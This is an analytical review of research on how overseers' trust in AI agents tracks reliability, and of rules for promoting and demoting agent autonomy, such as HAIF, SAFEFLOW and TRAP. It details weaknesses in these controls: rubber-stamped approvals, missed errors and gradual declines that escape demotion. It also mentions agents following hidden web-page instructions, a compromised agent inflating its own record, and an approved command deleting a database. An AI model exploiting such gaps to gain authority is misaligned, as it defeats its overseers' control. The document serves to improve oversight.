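Holland and Neyedli had expected trust to follow reliability once people received feedback. They suggest that feedback stabilised trust, because trust declined in both groups in earlier experiments without it. Those were separate experiments, so something else may explain the difference. The statistical test of the gap between the groups also appears to treat repeated ratings by the same person as independent, which would make the gap look more certain than it is. Average trust can also stay flat while some people's trust rises and others' falls.

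The result seems to contradict the drone studies, in which many people's trust visibly responded to individual successes and failures, but both could be true. A person may lower her rating after a failure, then return to her first impression over the next few trials. If this happens, ratings taken after every tenth trial would miss most of the dips, and an overseer's visible reaction to an agent's mistakes would not show that her trust follows the agent's reliability over the longer term.

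### Comparing trust with trustworthiness as people work

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a testbed designed to detect such mismatches as they happen. The testbed estimates how trustworthy a chatbot is and how much its user trusts it, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports overtrust or undertrust when the gap exceeds a threshold. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 logged steps. A researcher inserted flaws into some of the chatbot's answers without telling the participants.

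The estimate of the user's trust did not change in 16 of the 25 cases where the chatbot got worse. A standard warning to check the output also had little effect. When it appeared alone during overtrust, the estimate stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps.

Ding and colleagues' results fit those of Holland and Neyedli but add little evidence about people. Ding and colleagues themselves say the results describe the testbed, not its users. About 85% of the weight in the trust estimate comes from whether the user accepted the chatbot's answer, so it mostly measures reliance. If a user became suspicious but kept accepting answers, the estimate might barely change. The chatbot's own score depends on the researcher's judgement of each flaw. It started every session at 0.925, which was the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test. Users' estimated trust started lower, at 0.66 on average, so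 the testbed classified all 15 people as undertrusting before they saw any answers.

The project is more useful for showing how the timing of log entries can make users appear to overtrust a system. The testbed lowered the chatbot's score when the researcher inserted a flaw, but it updated the user's trust only after the user had read and rated the answer. In one session, the gap between the two jumped from 0.15 to 0.38 when a flaw was inserted and fell back to 0.16 one step later, after the participant had responded. Most of that apparent overtrust came from the delay. A company would make the same error if it recorded an agent's faults when they occurred and compared them with an overseer's trust before she could have known about them.

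### Beliefs that carry over

An overseer's experience with an AI agent on one task can affect how much she trusts it on another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people do ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures, in varying order. The AI's scripted answers were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. Because these estimates are probabilities, they are easier to compare with the AI's reliability than trust ratings are.

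Participants carried some of their belief from one task into the next. A belief that was ten points higher at the end of one task went with a belief about three points higher at the start of the next. A simpler analysis that ignores lasting differences between people gives about four points, so some of the link may come from people who rate everything high. Biswas and colleagues regard any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict, since a system's performance on one task is some evidence of how well it was built. Carry-over is still risky, because a developer who has watched an agent write excellent unit tests may expect too much of it when she first lets it change infrastructure.

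Within a task, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only by about half as much as Bayes' rule implied. Biswas and colleagues calculated the Bayesian change by asking participants beforehand what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. For example, someone who starts at 60% and says she would move to 64% after a success and 54% after a failure is treating her opinion as if it rested on nine earlier observations. A first success should therefore move her by four points, but the typical participant moved by about two. Many participants gave inconsistent or unusable predictions, which the researchers had to exclude or replace with a standard value.

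These beliefs affected whether people delegated. For a participant who was equally likely to delegate or answer herself, believing the AI to be ten points more accurate was associated with a rise in the chance of delegating from 50% to about 55%, with the other belief held constant. Ten points more confidence in her own ability was associated with a fall to about 46%, again with the other belief held constant. Both effects are modest, but the second fits Lee and See's view that self-confidence changes reliance independently of trust.

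### Beliefs that don't move

On average, people move "half as much" as they should, but few individual responses look like that. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same 7,200 trials and found that the stated belief did not change in 67.3% of them. When it did change, the average movement was about 95% of the Bayesian step. Stated beliefs were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person had expected. Such outcomes also call for the largest steps, which probably explains why the overall figure is about a half even though only a third of the reports moved.

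Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people ignore most evidence and learn almost perfectly from the rest, because choosing only the reports that changed makes the changes look larger. A person who thinks in round numbers could produce the same pattern. If each success should raise her belief by two points, she might stay at 70% for four trials and jump to 80% on the fifth. Others may have changed their minds slightly without bothering to report it, or may have grown tired of answering the same question.

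When a person's trust ratings stay flat, her trust may have converged, it may be unresponsive to experience, or it may have changed without her reporting it. Her behaviour can help to distinguish these cases. If she delegates more while her stated belief stays at 70%, and her confidence in herself hasn't changed, her actual belief has probably changed. If neither her delegation nor her stated belief changes, a researcher can alter the system's reliability and see whether she responds. Her trust should start to change again if it had converged, but it will stay the same if she never learned from experience.

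### From an hour to several months

Chung and Yang's participants completed 100 trials in about half an hour, with a detector whose reliability never changed. A developer who gives an agent five jobs a day would take four weeks to reach 100. In that time she would forget some of the results, talk to colleagues and take on new kinds of work, and the provider might replace the model behind her agent. Guo and Yang list constant reliability and the short duration among the limits of their model. The number of trials that trust took to settle in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to how many weeks it will take at work, and the shares of the three types may also differ.

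Trust can probably settle at the wrong level at work too, because this depends only on how people weigh their experiences, not on how long they take to gather them. First impressions and trust carried over from other tasks also seem likely to matter at work, although their effects might fade over months or strengthen as habits form. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show which.

Participants also learned after every trial whether the system had been right, but an agent's overseer often doesn't find out. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and its overseer notices 40% of its mistakes, about the share of silent defects that the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed. In 100 tasks, she sees four failures and 96 apparent successes. If she counts each failure double, her trust will approach 0.92, close to the agent's real reliability of 0.90. She gives too much weight to the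 failures she sees but misses most failures, and these errors nearly cancel out. If she learned to give failures and successes equal weight but still missed as many failures, her trust would rise to 0.96 and become less accurate.

At work, a person's trust in an AI system also determines what evidence she gets about it. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's answer even when they had chosen to answer themselves, so a sceptic could learn that it was better than she thought. A developer who stops giving infrastructure changes to an agent no longer sees how well it handles them, and her trust may stay low long after the agent has improved. Her trust ratings would look settled because she was getting no new evidence. A company could check for this by having the agent draft some of those changes in a safe copy of the infrastructure and showing her the results. None of these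 experiments let people move a system between autonomy levels, so they don't show how much the agent's results would have to improve before she gave the work back.

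## Rules for raising and lowering an agent's autonomy

An overseer's trust can settle at the wrong level, so some designers want changes in an agent's autonomy level to follow written rules rather than the overseer's impressions. Most of these rules raise autonomy slowly and lower it quickly. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that share their work with AI, requires several good work cycles before the AI's autonomy is raised, but lets any team member lower it immediately without formal approval.

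The main argument for this asymmetry is that promoting an agent too late wastes some time on approvals, while promoting it too early may lead to the loss of a database. Bara adds that organisations under pressure to deliver tend to keep delegating more, and fast demotion works against that tendency.

However, demoting an agent quickly offers limited protection, because it usually hands decisions back to a person. If that person approves most dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the demoted agent can still do most of the same damage. Demotion also produces more approval requests, which probably increase approval fatigue.

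### Who decides, and on what evidence

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give each of an agent's skills its own level of autonomy. The agent at first only observes, then writes drafts in isolation, then prepares work for a person to approve, and finally acts alone under monitoring. Promotion depends mainly on the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The rate for the latest batch must be below a set limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the company has an automatic quality score, enough outputs must pass that too. A person then has to authorise the promotion.

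In *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025), another AI model, the verifier, makes the decision. The levels determine which information an agent may see and act on, not which actions need approval, but the same promotion rule could work for either.

| | Digital Apprentice | HAIF | SAFEFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has a level | Each skill | Each type of task | Each agent, user or outside service |
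| Evidence for promotion | A low and falling correction rate | 3, 5 or 8 cycles with few errors and no critical ones | A score based on the last 100 operations |
| Who approves promotion | A person | The team | The verifier |
| What triggers demotion | Too many corrections, or inputs too unlike earlier ones | A critical error, two bad cycles, or too few people to check the work | One violation |
| Who demotes | The system, automatically | Any team member | The verifier |

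The Digital Apprentice promotes an agent only if its correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier, so an agent that never needed correcting can't qualify. An agent with a steady, low rate qualifies only when chance makes the latest batch look better. Waiving this requirement for agents whose correction rate is already well below the limit could fix the flaw.

HAIF's rule has a different weakness because it counts time instead of tasks. Promotion takes three cycles from the first tier to the second, five to the third and eight to the fourth. If a cycle is a two-week sprint, as in Bara's illustrative scenario, reaching the fourth tier takes at least 32 weeks, but an agent could do hundreds of tasks in that time or only a handful. Bara describes the thresholds as reasoned estimates that still need calibration, and has not tested the framework in the field.

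SAFEFLOW counts operations and gives more weight to those involving sensitive information, so an agent can't earn much trust by handling only public data. Li and colleagues' benchmark tests how agents cope with deceptive screens and with sharing resources, but it doesn't test whether raising an agent's trust level was justified.

### How much evidence a promotion needs

SAFEFLOW's score is the mean of a Beta distribution, the same curve that Guo and Yang use to model human trust. It starts from a uniform prior, meaning that every success rate is equally likely before the agent has done anything. If every operation has a weight of 1, the score is

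score = (1 + successes) ÷ (2 + successes + violations)

The verifier may promote the agent once its score exceeds a threshold, for which Li and colleagues suggest 0.98. A new agent passes 0.98 after 49 straight successes, since 50 ÷ 51 is just over 0.98. An agent with one violation on its record needs 98 successes. Two violations in the last 100 operations rule out promotion, because the other 98 successes give a score of only 0.97.

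These numbers depend heavily on the weights, which Li and colleagues leave open. If each operation has a weight of 2, 25 straight successes are enough to reach the 0.98 threshold. If each has a weight of 0.1, a full window of 100 successes gives a score of only 0.92. A company that adopted the threshold without choosing the weights carefully would have little idea how strict its rule was.

The score is also only a best estimate, because an agent with a high failure rate can have a lucky run. A careful designer would therefore calculate the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the agent's record. After n successes and no failures, that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence.

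| Straight successes | Score | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.929 | 22% |
| 49 | 0.980 | 5.9% |
| 149 | 0.993 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 0.997 | 1.0% |

A team that uses HAIF and gives its agent four tasks of one type per cycle will have seen only 12 of those tasks when the agent first becomes eligible for promotion. An agent that fails 22% of the time would complete all 12 about one time in 20.

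The more harm a mistake would do, the more evidence is needed before raising an agent's autonomy. In the earlier example, a developer could stop checking clean-ups once their error rate was below about 1.4%, and infrastructure changes once theirs was below about 0.1%. To establish these rates at 95% confidence, she would have to see about 215 clean-ups and 2,900 infrastructure changes without an error. At five of each a day, that would take about nine weeks for clean-ups and more than two years for infrastructure changes. A record of ordinary work can therefore justify more autonomy when mistakes are minor, but hardly ever when they are serious.

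Even these numbers hold only if someone examines the record once, at a time chosen in advance. SAFEFLOW can calculate its score at any moment, which gives a mediocre agent many chances to score well. An agent that commits a violation in 5% of its operations has a 3.7% chance of committing at most one violation in a given 100 operations. Over 1,000 operations, its chance of doing so in at least one of ten separate blocks of 100 is about 31%. Weber and Taneja limit the problem by checking for promotion only in batches that don't overlap, although an agent with enough batches will still eventually pass one by chance.

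### When a good record reflects poor checking

This arithmetic assumes that somebody notices the failures. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its outputs wrong and its reviewer corrects 39% of the errors, as the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did with silent defects. The correction rate is 3.9%, below a limit of 5%. If the reviewer gets tired and corrects only 20% of the errors, the rate falls to 2%. Under *The Digital Apprentice*, this would count as an improvement, and so as a reason for promotion. Weber and Taneja recommend periodically seeding faults to check whether reviewers are still paying attention.

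The same problem affects the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), which has four levels of autonomy, from Intern to Principal. A Junior agent needs a person's approval for every action. If people accept more than 95% of its recommendations over four weeks, it becomes eligible for a level at which it acts first and notifies people afterwards. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so an average coding agent would meet this condition whether or not anyone read its requests. The framework lists approval fatigue as a risk of the Junior level but treats approvals as evidence of accuracy.

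Missed errors also delay demotion. HAIF's third tier replaces full review with sampling, and Bara recommends that teams without past data start by checking 20% of the AI's output. If an agent produces 50 outputs per cycle and gets 5% of them wrong, the team checks ten and has a 60% chance of finding no errors. In Bara's scenario, sampling misses a faulty unit test, which the team finds only during integration. The team then raises the sampling rate from 15% to 25% instead of demoting the agent. That seems sensible, since the team caught the error before release and mainly lacked information.

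An agent's record depends less on people's attention when automatic tests check its results. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair a large cloud provider's network, with health checks after each repair. If an agent fails too often on one category of incident, the system demotes it for that category, and if failures rise everywhere, all the agents can return to only giving advice. Malik, who works at Microsoft Azure Networking, reports that the system resolves over 90% of well-understood incidents by itself and makes unnecessary repairs in under 5% of cases. These are the operator's own figures, and they don't include how often agents moved between levels or how well they performed after a promotion. They are therefore evidence that the system as a whole works, but not that its promotion rule does.

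### TRAP, step by step

Few of these proposals specify their rules precisely enough for anyone to simulate them. An exception is the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP), which Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested on artificial data. The policy starts from three estimates between 0 and 1, which describe trust in the agent, the stability of its operation and the risk of the situation. "Trust" here is a number that software calculates, not a person's attitude. TRAP combines the estimates into a readiness score:

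readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Cut-offs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the score into bands for six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At each interval, the policy applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, the agent drops at once to the level that matches its new score, unless it is already lower. Its count of good observations returns to zero.
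2. If readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current band, the count rises by one. When it reaches three, the agent moves up one level and the count starts again.
3. In all other cases, the level stays the same and the count returns to zero.

Suppose an agent at level 3 has a trust estimate of 0.70, stability of 0.80 and risk of 0.20, which give it a readiness of 0.55. To reach level 4, it needs a readiness of at least 0.70 in three consecutive intervals. Trust then falls to 0.40, stability falls to 0.65 and risk rises to 0.70. Readiness is now about 0.26, and the agent drops straight to level 1. It can return to level 2 only after its readiness has been 0.40 or more for three consecutive intervals.

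The formula also makes promotion to level 5 impossible. An agent with perfect trust and stability and no risk has a readiness of 0.80, but promotion to level 5 requires 0.85.

### What the simulation found

Shihab and colleagues generated 100 sequences of these estimates, called traces, each lasting 100 intervals. The estimates worsened suddenly at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. The researchers compared TRAP with several other rules, including a symmetric one that requires three consecutive observations for demotion as well as promotion.

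| Measure | What it records | TRAP | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization stability | Share of intervals in which the level does not change | 0.970 | 0.965 |
| Restriction delay | Intervals from the start of the decline to the first demotion | 0 | 2.0 |
| Recovery time | Intervals from the start of the recovery to the first promotion | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Excess-authority duration | Intervals, out of the 20 in the decline, in which the level is higher than readiness supports | 0.8 | 9.8 |

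TRAP restricted the agent immediately, which greatly reduced the time the agent spent with too much authority. The two authorization stability scores barely reflect this difference. They correspond to about 3.0 and 3.5 changes of level per trace, and they don't measure whether the changes came at the right time.

TRAP's faster recovery is less impressive than it looks. It promoted the agent earlier in only 34 of the 99 traces that allow a comparison, and at the same time in the other 65. Much of the gap between 10.7 and 17.1 probably arises because recovery time ends with the first promotion, not with the return to the original level, and the first promotion is easier for an agent that has fallen further. If readiness falls to 0.33, for example, TRAP moves the agent to level 1 and can promote it again at 0.40. The symmetric rule demotes an agent only when readiness is 0.05 below its band,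 so it would leave this one at level 2 and promote it at 0.55. TRAP's earlier promotion would only return the agent to level 2, which it never lost under the symmetric rule.

Requiring more evidence slowed recovery. TRAP's recovery time was 9.5 intervals when it required two qualifying observations instead of three, and 11.7 when it required four. During recovery, TRAP granted 55.5% of its promotions while the trust estimate was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% for the symmetric rule.

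### Gradual decline

In another experiment, Shihab and colleagues spread a decline of the same size over several intervals. The table shows for how many of the 20 intervals the agent had more authority than its readiness supported.

| Decline spread over | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Level never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
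| 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

TRAP's advantage disappeared because only a sharp drop can lower an agent's level. If readiness falls by 0.09 per interval, it goes from 0.60 to 0.15 in five intervals, from the level 3 band to the level 0 band. The agent still stays at level 3 because no single drop exceeds 0.10. When the decline took ten or 20 intervals, TRAP did not demote the agent in any of the 100 traces. It did slightly worse than a rule that never changes the level, because it had promoted a few agents before the decline began. The figure for 20 intervals is lower only because readiness took longer to fall below the agent's level.

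During these gradual declines, TRAP's authorization stability rose to between 0.997 and 0.998. A company that judged the policy by how rarely levels changed would have rated it highest when it provided the least protection.

Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on how low readiness is, but have not tested it. It seems necessary, because readiness can decline gradually even when an agent starts failing suddenly. Suppose the trust estimate is the agent's success rate over its last 100 tasks, and a previously flawless agent starts failing every second task. Each task then lowers the estimate by 0.005 on average and readiness by half of that. Unless the other estimates change too, readiness would fall by more than 0.10 within an interval only if the interval contained more than 40 tasks. An estimate based on fewer tasks would react faster, but the policy would then also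 demote agents for ordinary bad luck.

The simulation involved no people or live agents. Its estimates were random numbers drawn from ranges that the researchers chose, and its levels carried no actual permissions. Excess authority was also defined as a level above the one that TRAP's own readiness score supports, so if the score overrates an agent, the agent can hold too much authority without the measure detecting it. The simulation shows how the rule behaves, including a serious fault that follows from its logic, but not how often real agents would trigger that fault.

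### The same readings at different levels

TRAP's decisions depend on an agent's history as well as its present condition, which is called path dependence. In an earlier study, Shihab and two co-authors constructed different histories that led to the same current readings, then measured the difference between the highest and lowest autonomy levels an agent with those readings could hold. They repeated this for 50 sets of readings, and the difference was three levels every time.

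In one case, two agents both had a readiness of 0.536, but one was at level 0 and the other at level 3. If the readings stayed the same, the lower agent would climb to level 2 within six intervals and stop there, because promotion to level 3 requires a readiness of 0.55. The other agent could stay at level 3 indefinitely.

Some path dependence is reasonable, since an agent that has just recovered from a failure deserves more caution than one that never failed. Path dependence also results from hysteresis, a deliberate gap between the conditions for raising and lowering an agent's level, which *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends to reduce oscillation. But because of path dependence, an overseer can't infer an agent's present condition from its level. If she gives more work to an agent at level 3 because it looks more reliable than one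 at a lower level, she may be responding to a difference that ended long ago.

### Whether a good record can raise the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, object to letting a good record raise an agent's authority without limit. They propose that users set a fixed ceiling on this authority when they first grant permission. Below the ceiling, a system may reduce the agent's authority freely and increase it when there is enough evidence. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling.

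An agent's competence is little evidence of its security. An agent that has written a hundred correct unit tests may still follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page. The test results and error counts used to decide promotion also often come from the agent's own session, so an attacker who gained control of the agent could help it qualify for more authority.

Another reason is that the agent may have changed since it built its record. The provider may replace the agent's model, or the agent may acquire new tools or store a false instruction in its memory. Zhang and Zhang propose that each grant list the changes after which it remains valid, and that any other change suspend it, even if the agent's next action is well within the ceiling. They also count a new task as a change, since an agent that moves from testing code to publishing it can do more harm with the same model and tools.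 Grigorev's accident shows a similar problem, since his earlier Terraform runs were poor evidence of what would happen without the state file.

This objection is more serious in the developer's example of two years of infrastructure changes, because her agent's model would probably change several times before she had enough evidence. *Recursive Governance* (2026) suspends an agent whenever its model changes, until the agent passes validation again, with no exceptions for agents in the first two tiers. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, instead demotes an agent if repeated tests or results from real use show that an upgrade has made it worse.

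Suspension is safer, but a company whose provider updates its models often would lose a lot of working time. Repeated tests can reduce that loss. An agent might redo overnight 215 clean-ups that first took nine weeks. This works only if the test tasks resemble the agent's actual work, which is much harder to achieve for infrastructure changes, where the danger often lies in details of the live system that a test copy lacks.

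Supporters of earned autonomy can partly answer the objection. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, argues that full access is risky because agents fail unpredictably, while read-only access wastes most of their value. It therefore favours permissions that grow with sustained reliability and shrink when performance worsens. The Cloud Security Alliance's framework requires more than good performance. An agent must also pass a security review, show a benefit to the business, have a clean incident record and obtain human approval. For the highest level of autonomy, the review includes simulated attacks, and a risk committee must agree.

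These requirements provide some of the outside evidence that Zhang and Zhang want, and the two sides are closer than they first appear. Zhang and Zhang accept gradual promotion below a ceiling, and the alliance confines even its Principal agents to an approved domain. HAIF also has a ceiling. It never lets tasks with severe consequences rise above the tier where a person reviews everything, however good the AI's record. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets the limit by how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume, rather than by how capable the agent is.

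Supporters in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* also stress that a company can revoke an agent's autonomy in seconds. Revoking it would stop a series of small mistakes, but it would not have saved Grigorev's database, which one approved command deleted. The case for a fixed ceiling is strong for actions that nobody can undo, because no realistic record is long enough to show that the agent is safe. A ceiling matters less for clean-ups, where a few months of work can provide the evidence.

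Zhang and Zhang concede that choosing the ceiling is difficult, since a high one protects little and a low one interrupts useful work. Human approval doesn't remove the difficulty. If a risk committee sees only a 95% acceptance rate and approves the promotion because of it, its approval adds no new evidence about the agent.

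## Promotion and demotion velocity: telling settling from fluctuation

Committees, written rules and overseers all change agents' levels, and each change can leave a dated entry in a log. A few months of entries can show whether an agent's level is settling or still fluctuating, but a single entry, such as Grigorev's one demotion, shows little.

There seems to be no standard published measure of this. The nearest come from the TRAP simulation, in which Shihab and colleagues measured the share of intervals without a change of level and the time an agent spent with too much authority. The first does not show how far the level moved or in which direction. The measures in the table are new and need only a log of level changes, but nobody has tested them on real overseers.

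| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Promotion velocity | Levels gained ÷ weeks |
| Demotion velocity | Levels lost ÷ weeks |
| Net change | Promotion velocity − demotion velocity |
| Total movement | Promotion velocity + demotion velocity |
| Reversal share | Moves in the opposite direction to the move before ÷ all moves except the first |

A drop from level 3 to level 1 is one move but a loss of two levels. An analyst can also measure velocity per fixed number of tasks instead of per week. This is fairer when the workload varies, because a week without tasks gives no reason to promote or demote an agent.

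These numbers measure an overseer's reliance only if she chooses the agent's level herself. If a written rule changes the level, they reflect the rule and the agent's results, and she may not have noticed the change. The log therefore has to record who or what made each change, and why.

### Three agents over 12 weeks

Suppose three agents start at level 1 and someone records their levels once a week for 12 weeks. Agent A's levels are 1, 2, 2 and 3, then 3 from there on. Agent B alternates between 1 and 3 to the end. Agent C has the same levels as A, but an update in week 8 makes it less reliable, and its warranted level falls from 3 to 1. The 12 readings span 11 weekly steps, so 11 is the divisor for each velocity.

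| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion velocity (levels a week) | 0.18 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| Demotion velocity | 0 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Net change | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Total movement | 0.18 | 2.00 | 0.18 |
| Reversals | 0 of 1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 |

All three agents gain two levels, so a manager who compared only the first and last weeks would see no difference between them. B differs from the other two in total movement, and every change in its level after the first reverses the direction of the one before.

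The timing of the movement matters as much as its size. A moves by 0.67 levels a week until week 4 and then stops, while B moves by 2.0 levels a week throughout. Falling total movement indicates that reliance is settling. Total movement that stays high, with repeated reversals, indicates that reliance is oscillating. If an agent keeps moving in one direction, reliance on it is not yet settling or oscillating.

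These measures don't show whether the level is right. C's numbers are identical to A's, although for the last five weeks (from week 8) C's level is two levels higher than it should be. Its overseer's reliance has settled, but it is too high. Only tests of the agent, and perhaps tests of the overseer with seeded faults, can reveal the error.

### Demotions by chance

A strict rule can produce a log much like B's even when the agent never changes, so such a log doesn't prove that the overseer is fickle or that she is one of the "oscillators" from the trust experiments.

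Suppose an agent does 20 tasks a week and has a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. A rule demotes it after any week with two or more failures. The chance of a week with no failures is 0.95^20, or 35.8%, and the chance of exactly one is 37.7%, which leaves a 26.4% chance of two or more. If one week with at most a single failure is enough to restore the higher level, the agent will lose that level about ten times a year and spend about a quarter of its time at the lower one.

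The reversal share doesn't help here. An agent that moves between only two levels has to reverse every time, so the share is always 100%. Total movement, about 0.39 levels a week, is more informative.

An agent can move up and down repeatedly when promotion and demotion share a threshold. One failure still allows promotion and two trigger demotion, so an agent that averages one failure a week can move either way by chance. *Eureka* (2026) describes the same problem in a research system that switches between a general and a specialised arrangement of agents. The system has only a noisy estimate of which arrangement is better, so a single threshold can make it keep switching between them.

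Credit-rating agencies have dealt with this problem for much longer. Löffler (2002), in *Avoiding the rating bounce*, simulated borrowers whose credit quality drifted at random from month to month, and sorted them into 17 grades with fixed boundaries. A borrower that has just crossed a boundary is usually still close to it, so a small step back reverses the change. At the moment of crossing, the chance of a reversal is 50%, while the chance of another change in the same direction within a year is about 18%. The simulation produced 0.39 second changes in the same direction as the first for every reversal, so about 72% of second changes were reversals.

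The simulated borrowers' quality wandered with no tendency to swing back and forth, but the fixed boundaries turned that wandering into reversals. If 70% of an agent's moves are reversals, an analyst should therefore first work out what percentage the promotion rule would produce for a steady or slowly drifting agent. Only an excess over that percentage is evidence about the person in charge.

### Late reports and single incidents

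An overseer who decides for herself can also make an agent oscillate between promotion and demotion if she gets information late, even when she responds sensibly to all of it.

Suppose an agent belongs at level 2 on a three-level scale. At level 3 it gets bad results, and at level 1 its results clearly justify more freedom. Each week, the overseer reads a report and moves the agent up one level if the results were too good for its level, moves it down one if they were bad, and otherwise leaves it where it is. With up-to-date reports, the agent goes from level 1 to level 2 and stays there. If the reports are two weeks old, its levels over 12 weeks are 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, and the cycle continues. She keeps promoting the agent based on old reports about level 1, and by the time she learns how it did at level 3, it has been there for three weeks.

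This log is easy to misread because only two of the five later moves are reversals, even though total movement is 0.55 levels a week. The agent passes through level 2 on its way up and down, so many of its moves continue in the same direction. Comparing net change with total movement helps avoid the misreading. The two are equal for A, but this agent's net change is a third of its total movement, and its net change over a full eight-week cycle is zero.

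Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, borrows a result from control theory about how delay affects corrections. If someone corrects a gap at a rate of c per week, using information that is d weeks old, the gap dies out only if c × d is less than π/2, or about 1.57. At that value the swings continue, and above it they grow. The book is conceptual, with no measurements, and applies the result to the gap between an agent's successive acts. If the result carries over to autonomy levels, an overseer who corrects at a rate of half the gap per week can work with information up to about three weeks old, and doubling the rate halves that limit. The overseer in the example closes a one-level gap at one level a week with two-week-old reports, so the product is 2, which is above 1.57. Levels move in steps and can't swing beyond the ends of the scale, so the formula is only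 a rough guide, but it suggests that fast corrections are risky when information arrives late.

A strong reaction to a single incident has a similar effect. If the overseer of the 95% agent demoted it after any failure, she would do so in 64% of weeks. Guo and Yang found that failures affect most people's trust more than successes do, which suggests that some overseers will tend to react this way, though the study's participants rated their trust and didn't set levels.

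One failure is weak evidence that an agent has got worse. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that an update has reduced her agent's reliability from 95% to 90%. If the agent fails its next task, that chance rises to about 18%, because the worse agent fails twice as often. Four or more failures in a week of 20 tasks would instead raise it from 10% to about 48%, because that many failures are over eight times as likely from the worse agent. So a demotion after one failure has to be justified by harm so serious that even a small chance of another such failure is too much, as with Grigorev's database but not a badly named variable.

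People may overreact to failures that come close together. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), the more capable language-model agents checked a teammate roughly 60–85% less once it had proved reliable. They resumed checking after failures and reduced it again only slowly, and clustered failures reduced trust more than the same number spread out over time. These were AI agents judging one another, so the result may not hold for people. If it does, levels would swing more, because even an agent with a constant error rate has three failures in some weeks and none in others.

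### Two thresholds and a waiting time

Engineers damp such swings with hysteresis, the gap between the conditions for promotion and demotion. A score that wobbles inside the gap changes nothing.

The agent with 20 tasks a week can illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of this. In every row of the table, a week with at most one failure still earns the agent a promotion, and only the condition for demotion differs. The second condition resembles the one in Bara's HAIF, which allows demotion after two bad cycles in a row.

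| Condition for demotion | Average wait if the agent is still 95% reliable | If it has fallen to 90% | If it has fallen to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more failures in a week | 3.8 weeks | 1.6 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| 2 or more failures in each of two consecutive weeks | 18 weeks | 4.3 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
| 4 or more failures in a week | 63 weeks | 7.5 weeks | 2.8 weeks |

Requiring four failures nearly eliminates demotions by chance and still catches a fall to 85% in under three weeks. But a fall to 90% takes almost six weeks longer to catch than under the strictest condition. At two failures a week, that is about 12 more failures at a level the agent no longer deserves. The best row depends on how much harm those failures do compared with needless demotions. The bottom row looks sensible for clean-ups but would be a poor choice for infrastructure changes.

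A minimum dwell time makes an agent stay at a level for a set period before it can move again. It works particularly well when reports are delayed. If the overseer with two-week-old reports had to keep each level for three weeks, she would promote the agent to level 2, wait, read how it had done there, and leave it at that level. The dwell time has to be long enough for the results of the last change to arrive before the next decision.

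Hysteresis, a gap between two thresholds, can guarantee a minimum time between switches, called a dwell time. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves this under conditions that include a smoothly changing score, which needs time to cross the gap. A weekly count of failures can jump from zero to five and cross any reasonable gap at once, so rules based on such counts need a separate dwell time.

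Widening the gap is also an inefficient way to lengthen dwell time. In a formula Goujon takes from control theory, the average dwell time depends on the logarithm of 1 + h, where h is the relative improvement that a switch must bring. In his example, requiring a 10% improvement gives an average of about 12 seconds between switches. Reaching five minutes with the other settings unchanged would require an h of about 1,000%. Goujon presents these figures as orders of magnitude, and they concern fast decisions by software, but widening the gap would be just as inefficient at a scale of weeks because of the logarithm.

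A dwell time applied to every change would also delay restrictions on an agent that has started to fail. Goujon therefore applies it only to changes that expand what an agent may do. Restrictions take effect immediately, because refusing an action creates no new security risk. AWS similarly promotes an agent only if its score stays above the promotion threshold for a whole rolling window, but demotes it as soon as the score falls below the safety floor.

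This is safer, but if the trigger for demotion is too sensitive, chance failures keep an agent at the lower level for long periods and create extra approval requests. Suppose the 95% agent is demoted after two failures in a week and must wait at least four weeks to return. It would lose its level about six times a year instead of ten, but it would spend more than half its time at the lower level instead of a quarter. A company that wants immediate demotion should probably reserve it for serious failures and judge ordinary ones over a longer period.

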